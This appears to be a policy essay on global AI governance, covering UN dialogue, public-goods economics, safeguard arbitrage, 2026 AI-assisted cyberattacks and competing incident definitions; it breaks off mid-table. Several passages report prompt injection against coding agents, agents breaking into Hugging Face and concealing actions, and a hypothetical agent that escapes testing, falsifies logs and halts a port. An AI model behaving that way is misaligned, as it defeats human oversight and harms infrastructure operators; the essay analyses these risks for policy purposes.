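Pauwels warned in 2019 that states in the Global South would be early targets. As *The UN and prevention in era of AI* (2019) summarizes the report, countries that cannot build and protect their own systems may become "ungoverned cyberspaces", and a fragile state could become a liability for its whole region. Qi similarly argues that many developing countries are more exposed to cybercrime and AI-made misinformation but have fewer regulators and police to respond, so even a small non-state group can cause disruption across borders.

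A gang could take over the badly protected servers of a ministry in a small country and use them to attack a bank in Frankfurt. The attack would appear to the bank's security team to come from the ministry. The ministry may not know that anything is wrong, and may have nobody who could understand a technical warning. Training its staff would protect the bank as well as the ministry, so Germany has a selfish reason to help pay for it.

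Fairness is another argument for including all states. Countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say, according to the UN statement in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). In written submissions before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These priorities overlap, because a ministry that cannot test a model or investigate an intrusion can do little with a safety agreement.

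Surprisingly, Michael Kratsios and supporters of a response open to all states both want countries to build domestic capacity. They differ mainly over who sets the terms. Kratsios has offered other countries American technology and good practice, whereas a UN network could draw on several suppliers and give the countries receiving help a say in what they get.

The scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! consider access to AI the subject most likely to produce real commitments at the UN. Aneja and Gupta object that the UN too readily assumes that more access is good, without asking who profits or whether the technology works. More access can also weaken security. A clinic that connects an AI agent to its patient records gains a useful assistant but gives attackers a new way in. The co-chairs' summary partly answers the objection by calling for capacity, "not access alone". That capacity ought to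 include people who can secure what the clinic buys.

### Slowness, weak texts and enforcement

The UN has been slow. Member states called for a dialogue on AI in September 2024, created it eleven months later and held the first session almost a year after that. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, hoped the session would show that the UN was not "too slow to act", but a two-day meeting after such a long wait is weak evidence for that.

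A better reply is that a body that negotiates slowly can still set up a procedure that works quickly. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which nearly every state has accepted, a government must report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Diplomats took years to negotiate the regulations, but health ministries can follow them during an outbreak without negotiating again. Qi cites public health networks as a useful parallel for AI, though not one that governments could copy directly. The incident reporting that Bengio, Altman and Amodei requested could work the same way, provided states first agreed on what to report.

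Supporters of the UN concede more to the criticism that universal agreements contain only the weak terms every state will accept. De Mooij writes that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. Child protection stood out among the themes the co-chairs highlighted, which suggests that governments could start with narrow subjects on which they already nearly agree. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons takes the same approach.

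Another answer is to separate the general text from the detailed commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposes a global roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out, instead of another declaration of principles. If states could join the annexes one at a time, Kenya and Norway could accept a strict annex on incident reports without waiting for Russia. The universal framework would contain small groups, but any state could join them later, and all would use the same definitions.

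Some supporters look to treaties that went ahead without the great powers. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The essential convergence* (2026) announced a proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks, whose backers hope to learn from the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control. The 1997 landmine treaty has strong terms partly because its drafters did not have to satisfy the United States, Russia and China, which did not join. Most countries could still clear their own minefields and destroy their own stocks. An AI treaty without the United States and China would cover very few frontier models, so the landmine treaty is a better model for national defences and warnings than for limits on AI development.

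The hardest objection to answer is the lack of enforcement. The UN's own advisory body on AI wrote in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that compliance with existing principles was often voluntary. Aneja and Gupta add that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn its discussions into enforceable commitments.

The Center on International Cooperation replies that repeated debate can slowly create law. Customary international law binds states without a treaty when they consistently follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. If governments keep endorsing "meaningful human control" over weapons, for instance, a government that abandons it will find its position harder to defend. But this takes a long time, and states must act in line with what they say. A state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can also usually avoid being bound by it, and the United States and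 Russia are already raising many objections.

Aneja and Gupta propose a more practical remedy. They want the Dialogue to give national regulators tools such as disclosure rules, purchasing standards and ways to report incidents. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could then refuse to buy an AI system unless the developer promised to warn it about serious failures. A single ministry would have little influence over OpenAI, but the company might change its reporting if dozens of governments put the same clause in their contracts.

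## How many states must take part for protection to work

The number of states needed depends on what they are trying to do. A software repair protects a hospital whatever other countries do. But if a Norwegian AI company refuses to help someone plan a poisoning, the refusal achieves little when a company abroad will answer the same question. People who argue for national action mostly cite measures like the repair, while those who argue for universal cooperation mostly cite measures like the refusal.

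### Best shot, total effort and weakest link

In economics, a public good benefits everyone once it exists, including those who did not help pay for it. Each possible contributor is therefore tempted to free-ride, or leave the cost to others. A government can solve this problem at home with taxes and laws, but nobody can tax states, so they have to supply international public goods voluntarily.

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice, including two in which a single contribution determines the amount. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an international example of each type.

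| Type of good | What everyone gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The largest single contribution | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Limiting climate change |
| Weakest link | The smallest single contribution | Eradicating smallpox |

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the types with a city under siege. If several walls surround the city, one inside another, only the highest matters. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on all the work put into it, total effort matters. If the wall varies in height, the attackers will climb over at the lowest point.

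Hirshleifer found that free riding does the most damage to best-shot goods and the least to weakest-link goods. A member who neglects a weakest-link good loses the benefit along with everyone else. With a best-shot good, any effort below the largest is wasted, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to act. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions.

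Even so, somebody would almost certainly deflect the asteroid. Scott Barrett, whose book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies these ideas to relations between states, explains why in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If the benefit to the state with the most to gain is greater than the total cost, that state will probably pay for all of it, and the others will benefit for free. An American charity funded the research behind both polio vaccines for the sake of Americans, and the rest of the world now uses them. If no single state's benefit exceeds the cost but the group's combined benefit does, the members have to share the cost, as European states did for the physics laboratory CERN.

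With weakest-link goods, no member gains by doing more than the least careful one, so a group can get stuck at a low level of protection while each member waits for the others to improve. Varian shows that the member with the smallest benefit relative to its cost sets the limit. When costs differ between members, adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include a very weak one, whereas a total-effort system becomes more reliable as it grows.

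Bringing in the weakest member can require outside funding, as the eradication of smallpox shows. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would still exist if health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate the people nearby. International donors spent about $100 million on the campaign, which saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Yet Barrett describes the voluntary contributions as miserly, and the campaign nearly failed.

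### Where patches, warnings and safeguards fit

Finding and patching a software flaw is close to a pure best-shot good. In autumn 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70% of the world's websites, and governments and companies rushed to update their systems, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. One good patch can serve every site that uses the language. American banks and hospitals run much the same software as everyone else, so the United States probably gains enough from this work to pay for much of it alone, and its clearinghouse for software flaws does not need a treaty.

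Installing the patch is closer to a total-effort good. Each organization that installs it mainly protects itself, but also leaves criminals with one fewer machine they could use to attack others. A country that is slow to update therefore does some harm to its neighbours, but their own updates still help protect them.

AI safety research resembles writing patches, because one country's discovery can help everyone. AI Impacts (2016) put this research in the best-shot group, but warned that governments racing each other might neglect it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint research project because safety research may be underfunded by default. A few willing states would be enough to start it. The paper expected the American and British governments to lead the project with AI companies and civil society groups, since perceptions of AI risk vary around the world.

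Warnings are harder to classify. A warning resembles a best-shot good, because one government that spots a new attack can alert all the others. But if only that government has seen the attack, the others cannot make up for its silence. When the lung disease SARS broke out in China in 2002, the authorities kept it secret, and it spread around the world within weeks of leaving the country. Barrett notes that China had no legal duty to report it, because the international rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

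A warning network covers more threats with each member that can notice them and is willing to report them, so it behaves more like a total-effort good than a weakest-link one. Without China, such a network would still have passed on reports of outbreaks that began in Vietnam or Canada. For AI, the most valuable members are the states where companies train the leading models and the states where attacks are likely to show up first. Together, the United States and China can probably cover most escapes from laboratories, but they will be much less useful when a gang in one small country uses a downloaded model to attack another.

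A common definition of an AI incident would be easier to sustain once states had chosen one. Barrett compares such standards to the rule that air traffic controllers on international routes must speak English as well as the local language. A controller who ignored the rule would mostly cause trouble for local airports. Similarly, a state that used its own definition would find other countries' reports harder to understand, so it would have a reason to adopt the common one without the threat of punishment.

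Safeguards on AI models come closest to the weakest-link type, because a user needs only one model that will help. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in this group too, since a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Each government gets only a fraction of the benefit from its own prevention and cannot rely on other governments to do their part. Barrett therefore expects governments to underspend on preventing attacks and spend more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

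But a supplier with weak safeguards does not attract every malicious user at once. Some people will not know about it, and others will give up after a refusal elsewhere. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) studies "weaker-link" goods, for which the least careful member matters most but does not decide the whole result. This describes model safeguards better, at least against people who are not very determined.

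Protection also depends on how well AI laboratories secure their models, because a group that could never train an advanced model might steal one and adapt it. At the July 2025 roundtable of the Federation of American Scientists, experts worried that many leading laboratories still protected their models much as a university or start-up would. One careless laboratory is enough for a theft to happen, but there are few leading laboratories and most of them are in the United States and China, so these two governments could provide most of the protection against theft.

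### Security arbitrage in numbers

Security arbitrage means switching to a less protected model. Chan uses this danger to argue for common rules between the United States and China, while Zheng uses it to argue for including other countries as well. A simple example with invented numbers shows when each is right.

Suppose malicious users make 100 attempts to get dangerous help from AI, starting 80 on models from the two leading states and 20 on models from elsewhere. A good safeguard stops 90% of attempts on models that have it. An attempt succeeds if the user gets the help, whether or not an attack follows.

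If only the two leading states adopt the safeguard, it stops 72 of the 80 attempts on their models. The other eight succeed, as do all 20 attempts elsewhere, for a total of 28 if every blocked user gives up. If half of the 72 blocked users switch to an unprotected model, another 36 attempts succeed and the total rises to 64. If all of them switch, all 100 attempts succeed.

| Blocked users who switch | Successes if only the two states adopt safeguards | Successes if every supplier adopts them |
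|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 10 |
| Half | 64 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 10 |

The proportion of attempts that succeed under the two-state agreement is 1 − ae(1 − s), where a is the proportion that start on protected models, e is the proportion of those that a safeguard stops, and s is the proportion of blocked users who switch to an unprotected model. With a at 0.8 and e at 0.9, the agreement prevents 72 successes per 100 attempts if no blocked users switch, and none if they all do. In the first case, universal adoption would prevent only 18 more.

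Adding a few more states helps only against users who do not switch suppliers. Suppose a third state adopts the safeguard, and ten of the other 20 attempts begin there. If no users switch, successes fall from 28 to 19. If all blocked users switch, all 100 attempts still succeed, because they can go to the remaining suppliers. A growing coalition may therefore make little progress against determined users until it includes every supplier with a capable model.

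The figure of ten under universal adoption is optimistic because it assumes that a user refused by one model would be refused by all the others. If each model independently missed 10% of dangerous requests, a user who tried ten models would have about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Safeguards in every country would work much better if companies also warned each other about people they had blocked, as Chan recommends for American and Chinese companies.

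Protection depends on covering the suppliers whose models are capable enough to be dangerous, and there are far fewer of them than the 193 UN member states. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that coordination has to cover the actors and activities relevant to the hazard, though it need not mean identical regulation everywhere. A country that develops no capable models could stay out of an agreement on safeguards without weakening it, unless companies or resellers moved there to avoid the rules.

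Even an agreement among all governments would not restore the safeguards on copies of open-weight models that people have already altered. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's government could probably do more about new releases than any other government, which is a good argument for Chan's starting point.

How much the existing copies matter depends on how capable they are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and the gap is still a matter of months. A safeguard that works only on the best closed models can therefore delay determined users only until a comparable open-weight model appears. A few months is long enough to find and repair many software flaws, but much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine for a new disease.

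Environmental treaties have a similar problem, which Barrett calls leakage. When some countries restrict a polluting industry, production can move to countries that do not. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, dealt with this by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. After a 1990 amendment, it also compensated developing countries for the cost of complying. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable trade restrictions, and the United States stayed out.

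In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) adds that Montreal was also much cheaper, because industry had good substitutes for the chemicals it had to give up. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is similar, because an AI company loses almost no legitimate business by doing so. Refusing to help with hacking turns away more legitimate users, because security teams ask many of the same questions as criminals. This is largely why Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Companies will probably accept common limits on chemical and biological weapons before they accept equally strict limits on hacking.

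### What attackers used in autumn 2026

No government seems to have published a figure for how many blocked users switch, but the attacks of autumn 2026 give some idea of which tools criminals can get. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used frameworks, which are programs that direct AI agents to probe a network for weak points. Security testers had developed them to find weaknesses before criminals did.

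The NCSC named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention. It was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The security firm Infrawatch found 8,105 machines running frameworks of this kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of these machines may belong to legitimate testers.

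A framework needs an AI model to run it, and the NCSC said attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller sells access to a company's model through someone else's account or connection. The use of open models supports Zheng's worry, because Washington and Beijing cannot recall those models by agreement. But the use of resellers supports Chan's view, because some attackers still want the companies' models enough to pay for illegal access, and the companies can try to close those accounts.

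Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cyber rules. The study shows that many malicious users start with a leading closed model, as 80 of the 100 do in the example. It does not show where they went after they were banned, which matters just as much.

Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month until June, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. The monthly total rose to 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, and 830 reports came in the first 16 days of October. The breaches since April exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice the country's population. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that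 many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI tools.

These figures do not measure the effect of AI, because the regulator counts reports and does not record which tools the attackers used. One attack on a shared service can also produce many reports, so attacks may have risen less than reports. For example, an attack on IDC Frontier, a cloud company owned by SoftBank, disabled services for 495 corporate and municipal clients, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. But other countries saw increases at about the same time, and AI probably had something to do with them.

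At the July 2025 roundtable, experts broadly agreed that AI had improved attackers' existing methods only gradually. One participant pointed out that criminals were already making plenty of money without AI, so they had little reason to build new tools. By autumn 2026 they no longer had to build anything, because frameworks and capable models were easy to get. In 2025 the NCSC expected most threat groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and this now looks right.

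Varian's model helps explain why attacks can increase without any new method. The attacker weighs the cost of effort against the prize, and the defender weighs it against the value of what is under threat. The attacker gives up if defence is cheaper relative to the stakes, but if attack is cheaper, the attacker keeps going and the defender has to do everything possible. An AI agent that searches all night for almost nothing makes attack cheaper, even if it only looks for old mistakes.

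The NCSC said that it saw no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. Common problems included leaked passwords and badly configured systems. This supports the national position more than any of the others, because a company can change its passwords without waiting for an international agreement. But some organizations will always be slow to fix such problems, and limits on capable models would give them more time.

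### How much the models help in biology

A biological attacker would need much more than an answer from a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helped beginners with the practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use mid-2025 AI models or a group that had only the internet. Participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus.

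Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, especially growing cells, at which 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

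The trial found no clear benefit, but so few people in either group finished that it could not rule out a useful one. It also did not test trained biologists, who might benefit from AI in other ways. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the trial is better evidence about that generation of models than about current ones.

If the result still holds for beginners, the difference between 28 successes and 100 in the arbitrage example matters less in biology than it appears, because most users who got answers would still fail in the laboratory. The same attempts could do more harm in cyber operations, where an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself. A government with limited diplomatic effort to devote to safeguards against today's attacks might reasonably start with hacking, even though those safeguards would cost companies more.

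Biology has other weak links, however. A beginner who cannot make a dangerous piece of DNA might order it from a company, and screening by nine companies achieves little if a tenth sells to anyone. An agreement on screening would need to cover the countries where these companies operate, which may not be the countries that develop AI. O'Hanlon's proposal to screen people who seek advanced DNA tools has the same difficulty. Because the possible harm is much greater than in most cyberattacks, even a small increase in the number of capable people could justify the effort.

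### What larger numbers cost

Connecting every UN member directly to every other would take 18,528 lines, because each of the 193 members would need a line to 192 others and each line serves two states (193 × 192 ÷ 2). If every state reported to a central hub instead, 193 lines would be enough. A small ministry would need to keep only one contact number up to date, and a new member would add only one line.

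If a hub fails during a crisis, everybody loses contact at once. Its staff also have to decide which warnings to pass on, and rivals would have to trust them. Two governments that expect to call each other often may still want a direct line, which they can have in addition to the hub.

The harder problem is getting many governments to agree on the rules and then keep them. Barrett uses pollution in the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share, to explain why two states have an easier time. Each country would prefer that only the other cleaned up, but both are better off if both do it. If Canada stops, the United States can stop too. This threat is believable because neither country gains by cleaning up alone, so Canada has a good reason to keep its promise.

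In a large group, threatening to stop cooperating if another member does usually fails. If one of 100 states breaks an agreement to limit pollution, the other 99 would mostly hurt themselves by giving up their own efforts. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to join, which was probably sensible but put little pressure on Washington.

An AI agreement would face this problem more with safeguards than with warnings. If one state allowed its companies to drop their safeguards, the others would gain nothing by dropping theirs. Members would have a little more leverage with warnings, because they could stop sending them to a state that never sent any back. But that would be a poor punishment for a state that lacked the staff to notice incidents, and attackers could then use its unprotected computers against everyone else.

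The UN has a hub for cyber incidents, but it took a long time to set up. Russia first raised the security of information technology at the General Assembly in 1998. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries recommended a directory of officials whom governments could contact about a serious incident. The directory opened in May 2024, after negotiations that were open to all UN members and proceeded by consensus. States can list both a diplomat and a technical expert, and more than 100 have joined.

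The directory took nine years to produce, which is a very long time for a list of contacts. Drawing on two decades of cyber policy, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) call global governance "costly and slow" in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, so it is not suited to every cross-border problem. They also list weak enforcement as a challenge. Joining the directory is voluntary, and an official who receives a call through it has no binding duty to help.

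Russia, China, the United States and their allies did accept the directory, despite disagreeing about almost everything else in cyber policy. They accepted it because it commits them to very little and does not require them to reveal secrets. The UN has also sent test messages to the people listed, which is an easy way to check whether they answer. States could add AI incidents to the directory's purposes instead of spending another nine years building a separate one, but they would still have to decide what counts as an incident.

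Verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention would have required much more of governments. The treaty took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a system for checking compliance. By 2001 the chair of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages, under which states would declare their relevant laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said the system would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of companies and of the country's own biodefence work. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed without American support.

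The number of countries involved does not fully explain this failure. The long negotiation among many states did give some other governments plenty of time to raise objections. But the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and 193 members, so a large membership does not make verification impossible. Chemical weapons are somewhat easier to check for, and both the United States and Russia were willing to accept inspections when states negotiated that treaty in the early 1990s.

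The United States was indispensable to the biological talks because of the size of its biotechnology industry and its defence research. It is at least as important to any agreement on AI, and its companies hold even more of the information that other states would want to see. Negotiating with China alone would leave out nearly 200 other governments, but American officials would still worry about exposing secrets, and the other party would be their main rival.

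## Whether states can agree on what the risks are

In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI. Five months later the panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out under the names of 40 experts, including two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. None of them spoke for a government, so the report shows only that experts from rival countries can agree on how to describe AI's dangers. Their governments find this harder, because an official who accepts that a danger is real may have to spend money on it or restrain a national company. Governments come closest to agreeing on which threats exist and probably disagree most about what counts as a warning sign.

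### How a scientific panel reaches agreement

A panel of this kind reviews existing research and does no experiments of its own. Its members debate what the research shows and write down what they can agree on. Whether governments trust the result depends on who chose the members, what evidence they used, who checked the drafts and whether any government could change the text.

The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments help set its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They work by consensus, so one delegation can delay a sentence for hours. The scientists can refuse any wording that their chapters do not support. In 2014 governments removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, though the charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

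A government that has approved every line of a report cannot easily dismiss its findings later as somebody else's opinion. But line-by-line approval takes a long time. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years. An AI report that took that long would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

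The UN panel works much faster. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who chairs it with Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch that the members had written their report in about a month and a half, according to a UN transcript. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 applications came in from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. Members have to disclose their interests, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings.

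A third body grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Governments could nominate advisers, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair leads the writing; 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser | Governments and other organizations nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them |
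| Who controls the text | The 40 members | The experts | The authors, but governments approve the summary line by line |
| Time between reports | One year, with short briefs in between | About one year | Six to seven years |

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report repeatedly. When the panel and the report agree, a government should not count them as two independent opinions.

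Governments argued about how much control they should have over the UN panel. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding its work, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. At the launch, Bengio defended the panel's independence by pointing to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He is probably right that independence protects the science, but it also means that no government has formally accepted any of the report. A reporter from the news agency AFP raised another doubt, reminding the co-chairs that the IPCC had also begun by explaining the science and that this had not worked.

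### What the UN panel concluded about security

The panel is most definite about cyberattacks. It reports that within a few weeks of testing, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best models' scores rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. AI agents are also targets. When attackers planted instructions in files or web pages that popular coding agents read, the agents carried out harmful commands as often as 84% of the time.

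Some of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the model that found the flaws. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel criticizes companies for assessing their own products and then relies on the companies' own results. The objection is fair, although the count of Firefox bugs came from Mozilla, which makes the browser, rather than from Anthropic.

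On loss of control, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's September brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had now been present together in a real system.

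The brief's immediate lesson from the break-in is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver lesson is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. A government that took only the first lesson would ask companies to improve their network security, while one that took both would also question how companies train their models. Either government could cite the panel to support its position. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that uncertainty about whether one will happen should not reassure anyone.

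The panel is much less sure about biology. It writes that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous organisms, but says it cannot draw confident conclusions about the extent of the danger. Its caution seems right, because the trial with 153 beginners found no clear benefit from AI.

The panel does not cover nuclear weapons, because the General Assembly restricted it to non-military subjects. It therefore cannot assess what would happen if an AI system raised a false alarm of a missile attack. Such a false alarm could do more damage than almost anything the panel does cover, and governments have no comparable UN assessment of it.

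The UN panel gives no standard measure of confidence for the subjects it does cover. The IPCC, by contrast, uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A government choosing between hiring cyber specialists and stockpiling vaccines cannot tell whether "may" means a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

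The report also does not identify the points on which members disagreed. Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on", but its disclaimer claims only a broad consensus and says that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues see this omission as a failure by the panel, whose job includes documenting disagreement as well as consensus.

Some differences have come out in public. In the panel's press release in July, Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high, which is stronger language than most of the agreed text. At an event in September, Joëlle Barral, a panel member who works for Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral's employer has an interest in calmer language, but Ressa also called for a more nuanced discussion at the same event. Bengio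 said that experts still disagree about what they can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence. They seem to agree fairly well on what AI systems have already done, but much less on what future ones will do.

### How governments responded

The General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The United States later asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it, according to the UN. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

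Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate". The panel cannot set rules and declines to make recommendations, so this description of it is wrong. But the American suspicion has some basis. The panel reports to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy, and when Secretary-General Guterres presented its findings, he urged governments not to wait. The report states that the rise of AI agents "demands action". A government that opposes global rules could reasonably regard a global assessment as a step towards them.

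Other governments wanted different things from the panel. Ukraine supported it in principle but objected to the Russian member, citing links to a state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

The American vote was about the panel's role and does not show that Washington rejects the panel's facts. At the Security Council, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI but acknowledged that the technology was advancing rapidly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. His government also tests models for the cyber abilities the panel describes. On cyberattacks, Washington and most of the panel's supporters therefore seem to disagree less about the risk than about what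 to do.

The speech by China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, showed less common ground. He argued that rival technology blocs would produce incompatible standards and put global security "in serious jeopardy". In other words, Beijing counts American efforts to dominate the technology among AI's dangers. Washington would hardly agree to list that as a shared risk, and Beijing would not agree to list the spread of Chinese models.

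The survey behind the UN's Global Risk Report also suggests that insufficient evidence is only part of the problem. Respondents said that weak coordination, a lack of political consensus, and mistrust prevent joint action on global risks. The question was not specific to AI, but all three obstacles are evident in the arguments over it. A better scientific report might build slightly more consensus, but it would do little to reduce mistrust between the United States and China.

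### The dangers that Washington and Beijing both test for

A good way to test whether two governments agree on more than wording is to give them the same case and see whether they reach the same answer. They probably would on weapons. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated that September, covers the same risks and adds nuclear weapons and missiles. Testers in both countries would fail a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent.

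The United States and China are further apart on loss of control. The Chinese framework includes the risk of AI systems escaping human control. President Trump has mocked people who warn of catastrophe, and the classified tests under his June order cover only cyber abilities. Yet the incident notices that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed would obviously cover an escaped AI agent, so the practical difference may be smaller than the speeches suggest.

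The two governments want opposite results on political speech. A 2024 Chinese technical standard lists content that violates "core socialist values" as the first risk, and requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it is not supposed to answer. In 2025 the American center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek partly on how often they repeated the Communist Party's narratives, and counted this against them, so a chatbot that gave Beijing's account of Taiwan's status could pass the Chinese test but score worse on the American one.

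If the two governments signed a statement that AI should be "safe and trustworthy", they would therefore be agreeing on much less than it appeared. A statement that no model should help anyone make a nerve agent would be narrower but mean the same thing to both governments. This is a good reason to negotiate over lists of specific dangers, as Qi Haotian recommends, and to leave out general adjectives.

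### One accident under three definitions

Governments also need to agree on what counts as a warning sign, but existing definitions of a serious AI incident differ in important ways. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in California and falsifies the logs so that staff do not notice. It gets into the control system of the port of Rotterdam and stops the cranes for six hours. Nobody is hurt, and the port recovers completely.

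The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Losing its cranes for six hours is serious for a large port but not irreversible, so the stoppage would not meet the infrastructure criterion. The Act also exempts most testing companies do before releasing a model. The port would probably have to report a cyberattack under separate European rules, so the Dutch authorities would hear about the stoppage, but perhaps not that an AI agent had caused it.

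The OECD published its own graded definitions in 2024. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an "AI incident" is one that has caused harm, which includes any disruption of critical infrastructure. A "serious AI incident" must meet much the same threshold of severity as the European definition requires. Under these definitions, the stoppage in Rotterdam would be an incident but not a serious one.

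The United States has no general federal definition. The nearest equivalent is "critical safety incident", a term in California's 2025 law on frontier models. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the cranes would not matter. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The falsified logs might qualify.

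| Definition | Does the Rotterdam case count? | The fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
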